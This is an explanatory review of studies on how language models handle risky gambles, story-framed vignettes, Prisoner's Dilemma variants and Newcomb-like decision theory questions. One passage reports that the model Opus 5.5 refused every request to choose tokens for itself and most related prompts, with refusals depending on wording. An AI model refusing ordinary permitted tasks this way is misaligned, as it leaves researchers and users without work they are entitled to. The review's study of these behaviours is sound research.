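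The 20% standard is too crude for a fair count of strongly risk-averse answers, because the largest possible premium varies between vignettes. In the school vignette, the risky curriculum leads to average test scores of 82 or 58, with an expected value of 70. Nobody who wants higher scores would accept a sure score below 58, so the premium can't exceed 12 points, or 17%, and even the most cautious model wouldn't count as strongly risk-averse. In another vignette, the number of users is either 50 million or 2 million, which allows a premium of up to 92%.

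For a fairer comparison, the researchers also measured where each certainty equivalent lies between the gamble's worst and best outcomes:

position = (certainty equivalent − worst) / (best − worst)

A position of 0.5 means risk neutrality, and 0 means the model would accept the gamble's worst outcome for certain rather than gamble. Each model then answered 16 bare dollar gambles of different sizes and spreads, and its answers were used to predict its position for a bare gamble with the same numbers as each vignette. The effect of the story is the gap between this prediction and the model's actual position on the vignette.

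By this measure, none of the vignettes reliably moved Sonnet 5, and only the pension fund vignette moved GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Nine of the 13 moved Opus 5, always towards caution. In the same analysis, the recipients and consequences in the token games never moved Opus by more than 0.04 from its prediction, while one vignette moved it by 0.44.

Detail can also make a model less cautious. Llama 4 was fairly risk-averse in the bare dollar gambles, valuing a coin flip for $400 at about $123, but it was nearly risk-neutral when the gamble came with a story. In its written reasoning about the bare gambles, Llama treated the decision maker's attitude to risk as unspecified and assumed one. The stories specified who was deciding and for what purpose, which may explain the difference. People who received no context in Engel and Rand's experiment also seem to have supplied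 their own.

The results of these bare gambles are hard to reconcile with the earlier test, in which Llama was nearly risk-neutral from $10 to $10 million. That test's prompt stated the expected value and asked for reasoning, which may explain the difference. If so, a model's apparent attitude to risk in bare money gambles depends partly on the prompt.

### The teachers' pension fund

In the pension vignette, the model manages the retirement savings of public school teachers. One fund returns a guaranteed rate each year for ten years. The other returns either 12% a year or 2% a year, with even odds. Mikaelson and colleagues say a risk-neutral model should switch funds when the guaranteed rate reaches 7%, the average of the two rates. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a guaranteed 5.5%, giving up at least 1.5 percentage points, or 21% of that average.

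But returns compound. Over ten years, $100 million grows to $171 million at 5.5%. In the risky fund, it grows to $311 million or $122 million, which averages $216 million. The right switching point depends on what the manager is trying to maximise:

| What the manager maximises | Certain rate worth as much as the gamble |
|---|---|
| Average yearly rate | 7.0% |
| Average wealth after ten years | 8.0% |
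| Average logarithm of wealth after ten years | 6.9% |

Logarithmic utility is a standard model of a cautious investor, for whom each doubling of wealth is worth the same. Even that investor would turn down 5.5%, so the models that accepted it were either very cautious or pursuing another goal.

Their replies suggest another goal, paying the pensions. In one reply, Opus took the sure fund because a decade at 2% would leave a shortfall, and teachers would bear the cost, while a surplus would help them much less. (The paper prints this reply below a prompt that offers 5.5%, but the reply refers to 6%.) This reasoning is sensible if the sure fund earns enough. Suppose the pensions require a return of 5% a year. The sure 5.5% is then always enough, and the gamble is enough half the time. If they require 7%, the sure option always falls short and only the gamble can succeed.

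The vignette doesn't state the required return, and the models made different assumptions about it. In another reply, Opus turned down a sure 5% because pension funds typically assume returns of 6.5% to 7%, so the safe choice would guarantee a shortfall. Gemini also gave both kinds of answer. Similarly, for the coach in Payne's championship story, the number of points mattered less than whether the team could still win.

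### How much autonomy an AI should want

In the autonomy vignette, the model is an AI system under one of two sets of rules. One lets it make a fixed number of decisions out of every 100 without human review. The other allows 80 if all goes well, or 10 if errors trigger a safety review. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected number is 45.

The paper quotes Opus 5 accepting a sure 14 independent decisions over a gamble with an expected value of 45. If Opus wanted as many of these decisions as possible, this would imply a risk premium of at least 31 decisions, or 69% of the expected value. In their quoted replies, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol choose the gamble, and each gives little reason beyond 45 being more than the sure amount. But their sure amount is 34, so the quotations don't compare the three models on the same item. A model that turns down 34 to get more autonomy should also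 turn down 14, so the contrast is probably real, though the quotations alone don't establish it.

This vignette moved Opus more than any other vignette did. The position predicted from bare gambles was below 0.5, and Opus's actual position was 0.44 lower. Its certainty equivalent was therefore very close to 10, the gamble's worst outcome.

This probably isn't strong risk aversion. Opus wrote that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake and that human oversight catches errors it might miss. It also took the possible safety review as evidence that the looser rules were unreliable. Someone who sees little benefit in a larger amount of something has no reason to gamble for it, whatever their attitude to risk. The same explanation may apply to the vignette about Opus's number of users, which had the second-largest effect on it.

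The reply may not reveal what caused the choice. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that models' explanations of their own behaviour are often unfaithful. Even so, goods that a model clearly has reason to want would make a better test of its attitude to risk.

A newer version, Opus 5.5, often gave no answer. It refused every request to choose tokens for itself and 69% of requests to choose for a person. In the autonomy vignette, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. The decision was the same in both orders, so the refusals seem to depend on wording. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused none of these prompts. The researchers left Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis.

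### Do newer models simply calculate?

Mikaelson and colleagues propose that newer models are more stable because they increasingly decide by calculating expected value. Rewording a question doesn't change the result of the calculation, so models that rely on it should become more stable and more risk-neutral at the same time.

That is roughly what happened in 15 OpenAI models of different generations and sizes. Among the full-size models, the average certainty equivalent in the 20-token game rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, while their answers varied less and less. The smaller models changed less steadily, but those in the GPT-5.6 generation were also within half a token of 9.5.

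Two changes to the prompt provide more direct evidence. Older models were closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time, and also when they could write out their reasoning instead of answering immediately. Both changes make it easier to calculate the expected value and compare it with the sure amount.

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that fits this account. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini answered lottery questions in the role of survey respondents in four cities, without writing out any reasoning. Both models were more risk-averse than the real respondents, but o1-mini, which could still reason internally, was closer to them.

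Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, allowed even less room for thought. Their 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to choose between two investment portfolios with a single token, which in this context means one unit of text, such as the letter A. All 12 were risk-averse. By the estimate for GPT-4o, a 10% expected return with a standard deviation of 30% is worth about as much as a 4% return with a standard deviation of 10%. (The standard deviation measures how widely the returns vary.)

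An inability to calculate can't fully explain the models' caution here. The prompt stated both expected returns, so maximising expected value only required picking the larger number, but the models often chose the less risky portfolio anyway.

The written reasoning in the Rethink Priorities experiments suggests the same. The team paired seven newer models with older ones from the same families, such as GPT-5.6 with GPT-4o, and collected 13,538 answers that went against expected value. Two other AI models classified the reasoning in these answers, and the team used only the classifications on which the two agreed well. Most of the models, old and new, stated an expected value in at least 93% of these answers, and arithmetic mistakes were rarely the cause. The older models often worked out which option had the higher expected value, then chose the other because of the story.

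Stories affect newer models' choices less often. They changed 11 of Sonnet 4's 21 results from the token games and vignettes, 10 of GPT-4o's and 13 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but at most one for each of their successors. GPT-4o ignored the story completely in 35% of the answers in which it followed expected value, compared with 93% for GPT-5.6. Mathematical training may be part of the reason, since Ge and colleagues found that it makes models' choices more risk-neutral, but the Rethink Priorities study didn't test the effects of training.

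The OpenAI models are a partial exception, because they also began to calculate more often. GPT-4o stated an expected value in 54% of its answers and GPT-5.6 in 94%. The long-run trend in stability comes only from OpenAI models, so more frequent calculation may explain much of it. In families such as Gemini and Claude Sonnet, newer models seem mainly to have started acting on a calculation that older models already made.

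### Thresholds and open goals

Models can be stable even when they depart from expected value, which suggests that calculating it is not the only source of stability. Mikaelson and colleagues tested six vignettes in which models were risk-averse. In three of them, a bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank, and changes to the prompt moved the models' positions by only 0.01 to 0.06. In the other three, a bad outcome only meant less of something, such as revenue or trips, and the positions moved by 0.15 to 0.24.

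The researchers tentatively conclude that a model's choices are stable when the situation points to a single rule, whether or not that rule is to maximise expected value. Suppose a bridge closes if its maintenance fund falls below $2 million, and the gamble would leave the fund with $1 million or $9 million. A model that treats closure as unacceptable will take any sure amount of at least $2 million, however the prompt is worded, even though this can mean giving up as much as $3 million in expected value. The crop vignette has no such threshold. It doesn't specify whether a harvest of 1 tonne per hectare would mean hunger or just a poor year, so the model has to decide how cautious to be.

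In some of the vignettes without a threshold, including the one about crops, most of the instability came from adding an instruction to maximise the quantity in question. This instruction supplies a goal that the vignette left open, so a sensible adviser might well change their answer. Some of what the researchers count as instability is therefore a reasonable response to new information. The size of the difference between the two kinds of vignette is also uncertain, because there were only three of each.

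### The same order of caution in other tasks

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on three tasks that didn't provide the odds and payoffs needed to calculate an expected value. The models steered a drone through hidden winds, decided how urgently patients needed care, and divided money among investments in a changing market. They also rated the danger in each situation from 0 to 100, so the researchers could compare how boldly different models acted when they gave the same danger rating.

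Five of the six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, ranked in the same order of caution in all three tasks. This is consistent with the large effects that stories had on Opus 5, because a model can be the most cautious in every task and still be far more cautious in some tasks than in others. The result suggests that a test in one field can help predict which of two models will be more cautious in another, though not how cautious either will be.

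The perfect agreement also depends on leaving out the sixth model, Grok 4, which took the most risk of the six in the drone task and the least with patients and investments. With Grok included, the correlation between the models' ranking in the drone task and their ranking in either of the other tasks falls from 1 to 0.33.

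## The Prisoner's Dilemma as a payoff table and as a story

In the gambles above, chance determines the outcome, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the outcome also depends on another player. A story can therefore change what a model predicts the other player will do and how much weight it gives to that player's payoff, as well as its attitude to risk.

### When cooperating becomes the better choice

With Robinson and Burden's payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, defecting is dominant for a player who cares only about its own payoff. Suppose instead that a chooser values each outcome at its own payoff plus the other player's payoff multiplied by a weight, w. The four outcomes are then worth:

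| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser cooperates | 3 + 3w | 0 + 5w |
| Chooser defects | 5 + 0w | 1 + 1w |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating is better when 3 + 3w is more than 5, which requires a weight above 2/3. If the other player defects, cooperating is better when 5w is more than 1 + w, which requires only a weight above 1/4. A chooser with a weight above 2/3 therefore does best to cooperate whatever the other player does, even if it cares more about itself than about the other player. Cooperation is then dominant for this chooser, and game theorists call such a game the Prisoner's Delight.

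With a weight between 1/4 and 2/3, the best choice is to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector, as in the game Snowdrift, also known as Chicken. A story can also make joint success valuable in itself, for example by describing a treaty that both leaders badly want. If joint success is worth more than 2 extra points to an otherwise selfish chooser, it should cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, as in the game Stag Hunt.

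A model that cooperates with allies and defects against enemies may thus be following a single rule with different weights. Its expectations matter too. At a weight of 0.5, for instance, a chooser should cooperate only if it thinks the chance that the other player will cooperate is below two thirds. People who played the "Community Game" seem to have done the reverse and cooperated because they expected cooperation, which looks more like Stag Hunt. (A player facing a copy of itself may have yet another reason to cooperate, if it expects both copies to choose alike.)

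### Four games in five settings

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, ran an early experiment with all four of these games. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, which newer models have long since replaced. They put each game into five settings: a summit between two nations, a meeting of two chief executives, a negotiation over environmental policy, a talk between teammates who both want a promotion, and a chat between friends. Each model played every combination of game and setting 300 times. The prompts always stated the payoffs in points.

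GPT-3.5 mostly defected. It often did so even in the Prisoner's Delight, where defecting is worse for everyone. In one explanation that Lorè and Heydari print, it treats 2 points as more than 3. Its choices depended more on the setting than on the game, but neither explained much of its behaviour. In an analysis of how much each game and setting helped to predict the models' choices, the highest score for GPT-3.5 was 0.016, compared with 0.186 for GPT-4.

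GPT-4's choices depended more on the game. It mostly cooperated in Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Delight, and mostly defected in Snowdrift and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Between friends, however, it always cooperated, whatever the game. LLaMa-2's choices depended on both the game and the setting, and it also cooperated most between friends.

The payoffs in Lorè and Heydari's Prisoner's Dilemma don't fit the explanation that friendship made GPT-4 care about the other player's points. Each player gets 5 points if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 2. Against a cooperator, cooperating is better only if 5 + 5w is more than 10 + 2w, where w is the weight a player gives the other's points relative to their own, so w must be above 1.67. Someone who cared about a friend's points exactly as much as their own, and expected the friend to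 cooperate, should defect, because 10 and 2 add up to more than 5 and 5.

In its explanation, GPT-4 called 5 points each the best mutual outcome, which makes sense for someone who dislikes unequal results. It also wrote that the friendship would matter beyond the points. But the prompt had defined the points as a measure of what was good for the friendship and consistent with the player's values, so GPT-4 was arguably counting the friendship twice.

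The prompts also set different goals, the largest profit for the chief executives and "the most harmonious outcome for your friendship" for the friends. Both prompts then added the goal of getting the highest possible score, so the friends' instructions conflicted. A model that gave more weight to harmony was following part of its instructions, so this result is weak evidence of irrationality.

Lorè and Heydari gave every game a setting, so they compared stories with one another rather than with a bare table. A later paper, *Same Game, Different Story* (2026), finds that the friends setting raises cooperation by 31 percentage points over the business setting, even after a deliberately cautious 30% adjustment. It reconstructs its figures from published results for games with the same payoffs as Lorè and Heydari's and adds no new runs, so it is not a replication.

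### Thousands of stories without numbers

A model may recognize that it's playing a game if the payoffs are stated, so Robinson and Burden had Llama 3.3 70B write stories that only implied them. The stories varied in topic (such as sport, business or global politics in a particular century), in whether the world was real or imaginary, and in whether the two sides were allies, enemies or neutral. There were ten topics and 100 stories for each combination, or 6,000 in total. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama read each story twice and chose an option each time, with the option labels A and B swapped the second time. The prompt included an instruction to ignore any future dealings between the two sides.

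Cooperation depended heavily on the relationship between the players. GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72% of cases, with neutral parties in 61% and with enemies in 44%. Llama's figures were lower and closer together, at 54%, 49% and 40%. The models ran at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from their answers, so these percentages mainly show how many stories led to cooperation rather than how often a model's answer to the same story varied.

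The topic also had a large effect, which a fixed attitude to cooperation can't explain. All three models cooperated at least 70% of the time in stories about 21st-century global politics, but in stories about sport the rates ranged from 26% for Llama to 50% for GPT-4o. Even changing the topic from "business" to "US business" lowered cooperation by 24 or 25 percentage points in every model.

Overall, GPT-4o cooperated in 59% of cases in both real and imaginary worlds. But among allies in 5th-century global politics, its cooperation fell from 98% in the real world to 37% in an imaginary one, and the other two models showed similar falls. A tester who looked only at averages would miss this effect, one of the largest in the study. The average covers 30 combinations of topic and relationship, so a fall of 61 points in one of them moves it by only about two points.

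The models often recognised the Prisoner's Dilemma. Depending on the model, between 16.5% and 70.5% of their written justifications mentioned it or game theory. But their choices varied just as much between contexts when they named the dilemma explicitly, which suggests that failing to recognise it is not the main reason for the variation.

Some of the variation was unrelated to the story. Swapping the labels changed the decision in 15% of cases for Claude and Llama and in 21% for GPT-4o. Still, the choices were fairly predictable from the topic, the relationship, the world and the order of the options. A statistical model using only these factors correctly predicted 70% of GPT-4o's choices, compared with about 59% for always guessing "cooperate". It predicted 74% of Llama's, compared with about 52% for always guessing the more common choice.

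### Did the stories keep the payoffs?

These results show that models respond to context. But unless the stories preserve the payoffs, the results don't show that the models depart from the dominant action. The examples Robinson and Burden print suggest that the stories didn't reliably preserve the payoffs.

In one story, the prime ministers of New Zealand and Sweden each decide whether to endorse a candidate in the 2020 American election. The model plays New Zealand's Jacinda Ardern. If both endorse, she is moderately satisfied. If she endorses alone, she faces a backlash, and if neither does, her satisfaction is low but stable. The story omits her outcome if she stays neutral while her Swedish colleague endorses. In the payoff table, that outcome is the 5 that tempts a player to defect. Without it, nothing in the story makes defecting dominant, and a careful reader could well choose to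 endorse.

In another story, the Eastern Roman and Sassanid empires each choose between building an army and investing in their economy. An empire that arms does better whatever its rival does, so arming is the defecting option. But both empires grow moderately whether both arm or both invest, so apart from the cost of a war, there is almost no gap between the outcomes that pay 3 (mutual cooperation) and 1 (mutual defection) in the table. The story also calls arming Decision A, which is the cooperative option in the other printed examples. Either this story appears with its labels swapped, or the study counted building an army as cooperation.

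A story about Apple and Google has the opposite problem. It states the companies' payoffs as "happiness levels" of 3, 0, 5 and 1, although the story writer had instructions not to state them.

Another difficulty is that Llama wrote new stories for each combination of relationship and world, so changing either one also changed what the two sides were deciding about. GPT-4o's fall from 98% to 37% may be due to the difference between real and imaginary worlds, or to the particular plots Llama wrote for each. Robinson and Burden acknowledge that many factors could explain it. A cleaner test would keep one plot and change only the word "allies" to "enemies", although even that could justify giving the other side's payoff a different weight.

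### Newer models and the bare game

Robinson and Burden found tentative signs that, within a family of models, the more capable ones defect more. Newer models fit this trend when the game is bare and lasts one round. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, a small Qwen3 model, GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three related games against one another. All except GPT-4o defected consistently, in most cases 100% of the time. Reasoning can't be the whole cause, because the models without it defected too.

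GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in a game about contributing to a shared pot, where it contributed only about 20% of the time. It doesn't seem to have cooperated out of generosity, since in some answers it identified one action as dominant and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". In Robinson and Burden's stories, its cooperation varied from 37% in one context to 98% in another. Comparing averages would hide how much the stories affect it, because its 59% average across them is close to its rate in the bare game.

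The newer models' defection is weak evidence of what they would do in a story, because they were prompted to maximise their own points. That instruction sets w to zero, which makes defecting the correct answer. Tewolde and colleagues' payoffs are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one player defects. A chooser should therefore cooperate whenever w is above 1/2, whatever the other player does. An instruction to consider both players' points equally would make cooperation correct in the same table.

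The same models also cooperated much more when it was in their own interest. On a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates, the average across all four games was 0.07 in the plain version. It rose to 0.59 when the models played the same partner repeatedly and to 0.80 when they could agree on binding payments to each other. They mostly justified these choices by self-interest. So their defection in the one-round game looks like competence at the task they were given rather than a general reluctance to cooperate.

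Modern models also differ in how much they cooperate when the game has no story. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models playing a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which the options were just letters. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Anthropic's models all fell between 69% and 72%, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%. These results don't contradict the defection in single rounds, because over ten rounds a player can reward cooperation and punish defection.

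*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number substantially changed how often five commercial models cooperated in a repeated game. This scaling does not change the structure of the game, including the weight of 2/3 at which cooperation becomes dominant. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more if told to act selfishly than if told to act cooperatively, which is hard to explain by any sensible reading of the game. A single bare payoff table is therefore a poor baseline for measuring the effect of a story.

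### The words "cooperate" and "defect"

Most versions of the game call the options "cooperate" and "defect", and a model may respond to these words rather than to the payoffs. Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, tested this by swapping the consequences of the two words. In the standard version, two prisoners who both cooperate serve one year each, and two who both defect serve three. A lone defector goes free while the other prisoner serves five years. In the flipped version, two prisoners who both "defect" serve one year each, and two who both "cooperate" serve three.

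Ong used three wordings of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The first named the game. The second removed the name but kept the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect". The third was neutral and described a competition over dollars with options X and Y. Ong ran each version 20 times and reported rates of defection. The table converts these to show how often each model cooperated on its first move, meaning it chose the option that is better for both players if both choose it.

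| Model | Named: standard / flipped | Unnamed: standard / flipped | Neutral: standard / flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 100% / 0% | 100% / 35% | 95% / 100% |
| GPT-4o, without reasoning | 100% / 0% | 100% / 70% | 75% / 70% |
| Mistral-Nemo, with reasoning | 100% / 0% | 90% / 15% | 89% / 75% |
| Mistral-Nemo, without reasoning | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 90% |

When the prompt named the dilemma, both models always answered "cooperate", even after its meaning had changed. The choice alone doesn't prove a mistake, because in the flipped version "cooperate" brings a shorter sentence in any single round whatever the other prisoner does, so a selfish player would choose it too. But in their reasoning, both models cited tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated game that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. They were applying a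 memorised strategy to a game in which "cooperate" no longer meant cooperating.

The models adapted much better under the neutral wording. GPT-4o with reasoning chose the mutually better option in 95% of standard runs and all the flipped ones. The neutral wording made GPT-4o's cooperation follow the payoffs rather than making it selfish. Ong recommends symbolic, neutral task descriptions for this reason. But the neutral prompts also replaced years in prison with dollars and the "game" with a "competition", so the change of labels may not explain all of the improvement.

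Ong also suggests that reasoning can strengthen a model's assumptions, because in the unnamed version GPT-4o adapted in 7 of 20 runs with reasoning and 14 of 20 without it. That difference could be due to chance, and the pattern reversed under the neutral wording. Both models are old, and Ong tested none of the newer reasoning models.

### The same game in a chief executive's office

A story that changes a model's choices may change how the model understands the situation, or only how it acts on that understanding. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) provides some evidence on the first possibility. In the study, three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, played repeated two-action games against an opponent whose strategy was hidden. To measure what each model had inferred about the opponent, the researchers asked it directly and also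 trained a probe, a simple linear model, to estimate the opponent's strategy from the language model's internal activity.

The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers, which suggests that the models contained information about the opponent that their answers didn't reflect. As the games went on, the models updated their estimates less and less like an ideal statistician. Sobotka and colleagues then presented the same payoffs and history of moves as a financial decision facing a chief executive. Both findings held, and the main change was that the smaller models became substantially worse at inferring the opponent's strategy, perhaps because the story added irrelevant text.

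A model can therefore keep at least some of its understanding of an opponent when a game is presented as a realistic story. If the same is true in the Prisoner's Dilemma, stories may change a model's choices mainly by changing its goal or the weight it gives the other player's payoff. These experiments can't confirm that, because the payoffs varied at random from game to game and Sobotka and colleagues didn't measure cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

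Their paper also slightly overstates what the chief executive version shows. One of its main findings is that models act poorly on their beliefs. In about 95% of games, the best response to the estimate decoded by the probe would have earned more than the model's own play. The paper concludes that this gap is also not an artifact of abstract presentation. However, the test with the realistic story repeated only the experiments on forming and updating beliefs. It did not repeat the experiments on turning beliefs into actions, which are the relevant ones for how a story affects choices.

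### Matched versions for current models

An ideal test would give the leading models of late 2026 the same one-round dilemma as a bare table and as a story, with the same goal in both, but no such test seems to have been published. A 2025 experiment by Engel and colleagues, cited in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), provided early evidence that framing changes how models play against each other, much as it does with people.

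*GT-HarmBench* (2026) comes closest, with realistic scenarios built on several kinds of game. Adding numerical payoffs to the scenarios made some models less likely to choose what was best for the players as a group. The drop was 15 to 30 percentage points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast became more likely to choose what was best for the group.

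Numbers may make a scenario look like a game theory exercise, where the expected answer is to defect. But they also add information that a model would have to guess from a story, and a model told that defecting yields 5 rather than 3.5 has a better reason to defect. The results are also mixed, so not all modern models become selfish when given a payoff table.

*A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* (2026) tests language models on matched versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra among the newest. A hospital manager decides whether to transfer emergency supplies to another hospital or keep them, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompts range from minimal context to a detailed background, and some add only neutral padding, which helps separate the effect of relevant detail from that of prompt length. Even the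 minimal prompt is about hospitals and emergency supplies, so the experiment compares shorter stories with longer ones, and there is no version with only a payoff table.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) contains a pair of prompts that are a better starting point for a bare comparison. Both describe ten rounds with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 and tell the model to maximise its total points. One offers the choice between "Cooperate" and "Defect", and the other between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. Since the payoffs and the stated goal are the same, any difference in play has to come from the description. A tester could then add allies, enemies or a hospital to these prompts one at a time, and remove the numbers last.

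## Newcomb's problem and copies of oneself: theory questions and practical choices

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more whichever choice the other player makes. But suppose the other player is a copy of you and will almost certainly choose as you do. With Robinson and Burden's payoffs, you can then expect about 3 points if you cooperate and about 1 if you defect. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, and each side draws on a general theory of rational choice. A researcher can therefore ask a language model which theory is correct, give it a practical choice where the theories imply different actions, and check whether its choice matches the theory it endorsed.

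### One box or two

The dispute goes back to Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. There are two boxes, an open one containing $1,000 and a closed one, and you may take the closed box alone or both. A predictor that is nearly always right has already forecast your choice. It put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

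Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. Your choice can't change what is already in the closed box, so let q be the probability that the million is there:

EV(closed box only) = q × $1,000,000
EV(both boxes) = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so causal decision theory recommends "two-boxing".

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that you would be happiest to learn you had chosen. It therefore treats your choice as evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right with probability p, the values are:

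EV(closed box only) = p × $1,000,000
EV(both boxes) = (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

When p is 0.99, these come to $990,000 and $11,000. One-boxing is better whenever p is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss.

Functional decision theory, a newer rival, also recommends one-boxing. It treats a decision as the output of a procedure and selects the output that would lead to the best results everywhere that procedure is run, including in the predictor's forecast. It differs from evidential theory in cases such as the Smoking Lesion, an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. On a simple reading, evidential theory advises against smoking because smoking is evidence of having the lesion. Causal and functional theory both recommend smoking for people who enjoy it.

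### How alike two copies have to be

The same reasoning applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let m be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you, whichever choice that is. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the evidential expected values are:

EV(cooperate) = 3m + 0(1 − m) = 3m
EV(defect) = 1m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m

Cooperating is better when 3m is more than 5 − 4m, so when m is above 5/7, or about 71%. Causal decision theory recommends defecting even when m is 100%, because your choice doesn't cause the other player's.

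Two copies of a language model don't necessarily match this often. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so two copies with the same prompt have the same probability of cooperating but may still choose differently. Suppose a model has data from past runs showing that it cooperates 60% of the time. Its choice then gives it no new evidence about its copy, and evidential theory recommends defecting. If it has no such data and treats every probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely, its choice is evidence, but m is only 2/3, just below 5/7, so evidential theory still recommends defecting. A model that defects against a copy may therefore be applying evidential theory with a probability of matching that is too low to justify cooperation.

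### What models say about the theories

Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems in 2024. They found that models' attitudes were consistent between theoretical questions about which decision theory is right and practical questions about what to do.

The current version, DTBench, comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to the research group Epoch AI, it has 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. The 407 capability questions have correct answers, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 ask about the model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing.

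The capability questions are now nearly too easy for the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly. A model that scores this high rarely misunderstands what a theory recommends, so its answers to the attitude questions are unlikely to result from confusion.

More capable models also tend to favour evidential over causal theory. Members of the DTBench team reported a correlation between capability and this preference of 0.8 across all models, 0.97 among Anthropic's and 0.55 among OpenAI's. The cause is unknown. Capable models may have the same leaning as weaker ones and apply it more reliably, though general capability still predicted a model's attitude after the team accounted for how well the model understood the particular scenario. Another possible cause is that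 the training data include a lot of text from internet communities that favour one-boxing.

When models can name any theory, they often choose functional decision theory. In an August 2026 test, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named it in 100 out of 100 answers. DTBench can't show whether their practical choices fit that theory better than evidential theory, because the two theories give the same answer to most of its questions. Someone who had run the benchmark explained in a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that it contains very few cases like the Smoking Lesion, since many supporters of evidential theory deny that it forbids smoking in realistic versions. The commenter added that a small fraction of the attitude questions directly ask whether the model agrees more with evidential or causal theory, and that it isn't obvious how a supporter of functional theory should answer. A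 consistent score on DTBench therefore mostly means that a model consistently prefers or rejects causal theory.

Informal polls on internet forums have also found that models favour one-boxing, though they usually involve only one or a few conversations with each model. In one poll from early 2026, all seven models took one box. The pollster then reduced the million to $1,001. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the closed box alone is then worth about $991 on average and both boxes about $1,010, so evidential and functional theory recommend taking both. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes, but Grok still took one after working out roughly the same figures.

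Grok's answer suggests that a model may have learned "take one box" as the approved solution to a famous puzzle, without consistently applying the theory that supports it. Another informal test points to the same problem: Claude Fable took both boxes under the standard prompt, but took one when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers. Both results come from very small samples, so they only illustrate how a model's choices could conflict with the theory it states.

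### Training Kimi K2.6 against itself

In August 2026, researchers reported an experiment testing whether training that changes a model's choices also changes any theory it derives them from. They trained Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on one-round dilemmas against another instance of itself, then asked for its views on decision theory.

Some of the 32 prompts described the two instances as market traders setting prices, climbers holding each other's ropes or captains fishing the same lake. Others were abstract, such as a choice between the words MOON and STAR. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points, or 10 in some prompts, and the cooperator lost 1.

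The training used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn a high score. At each step, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times. The score for each answer was the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. If about 90% of the answers cooperate, a cooperator averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 points and a defector averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Training therefore favours defection, even though every answer would earn 1 point if all cooperated and 0 if all defected. The scoring follows causal logic because it holds the other answers fixed when scoring each one.

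In 1,000 answers, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory after 70 training steps as it was before. It called cooperation with a twin irrational in none of 20 answers before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. It still answered almost 90% of DTBench's capability questions correctly, so it hadn't simply lost its understanding of decision theory.

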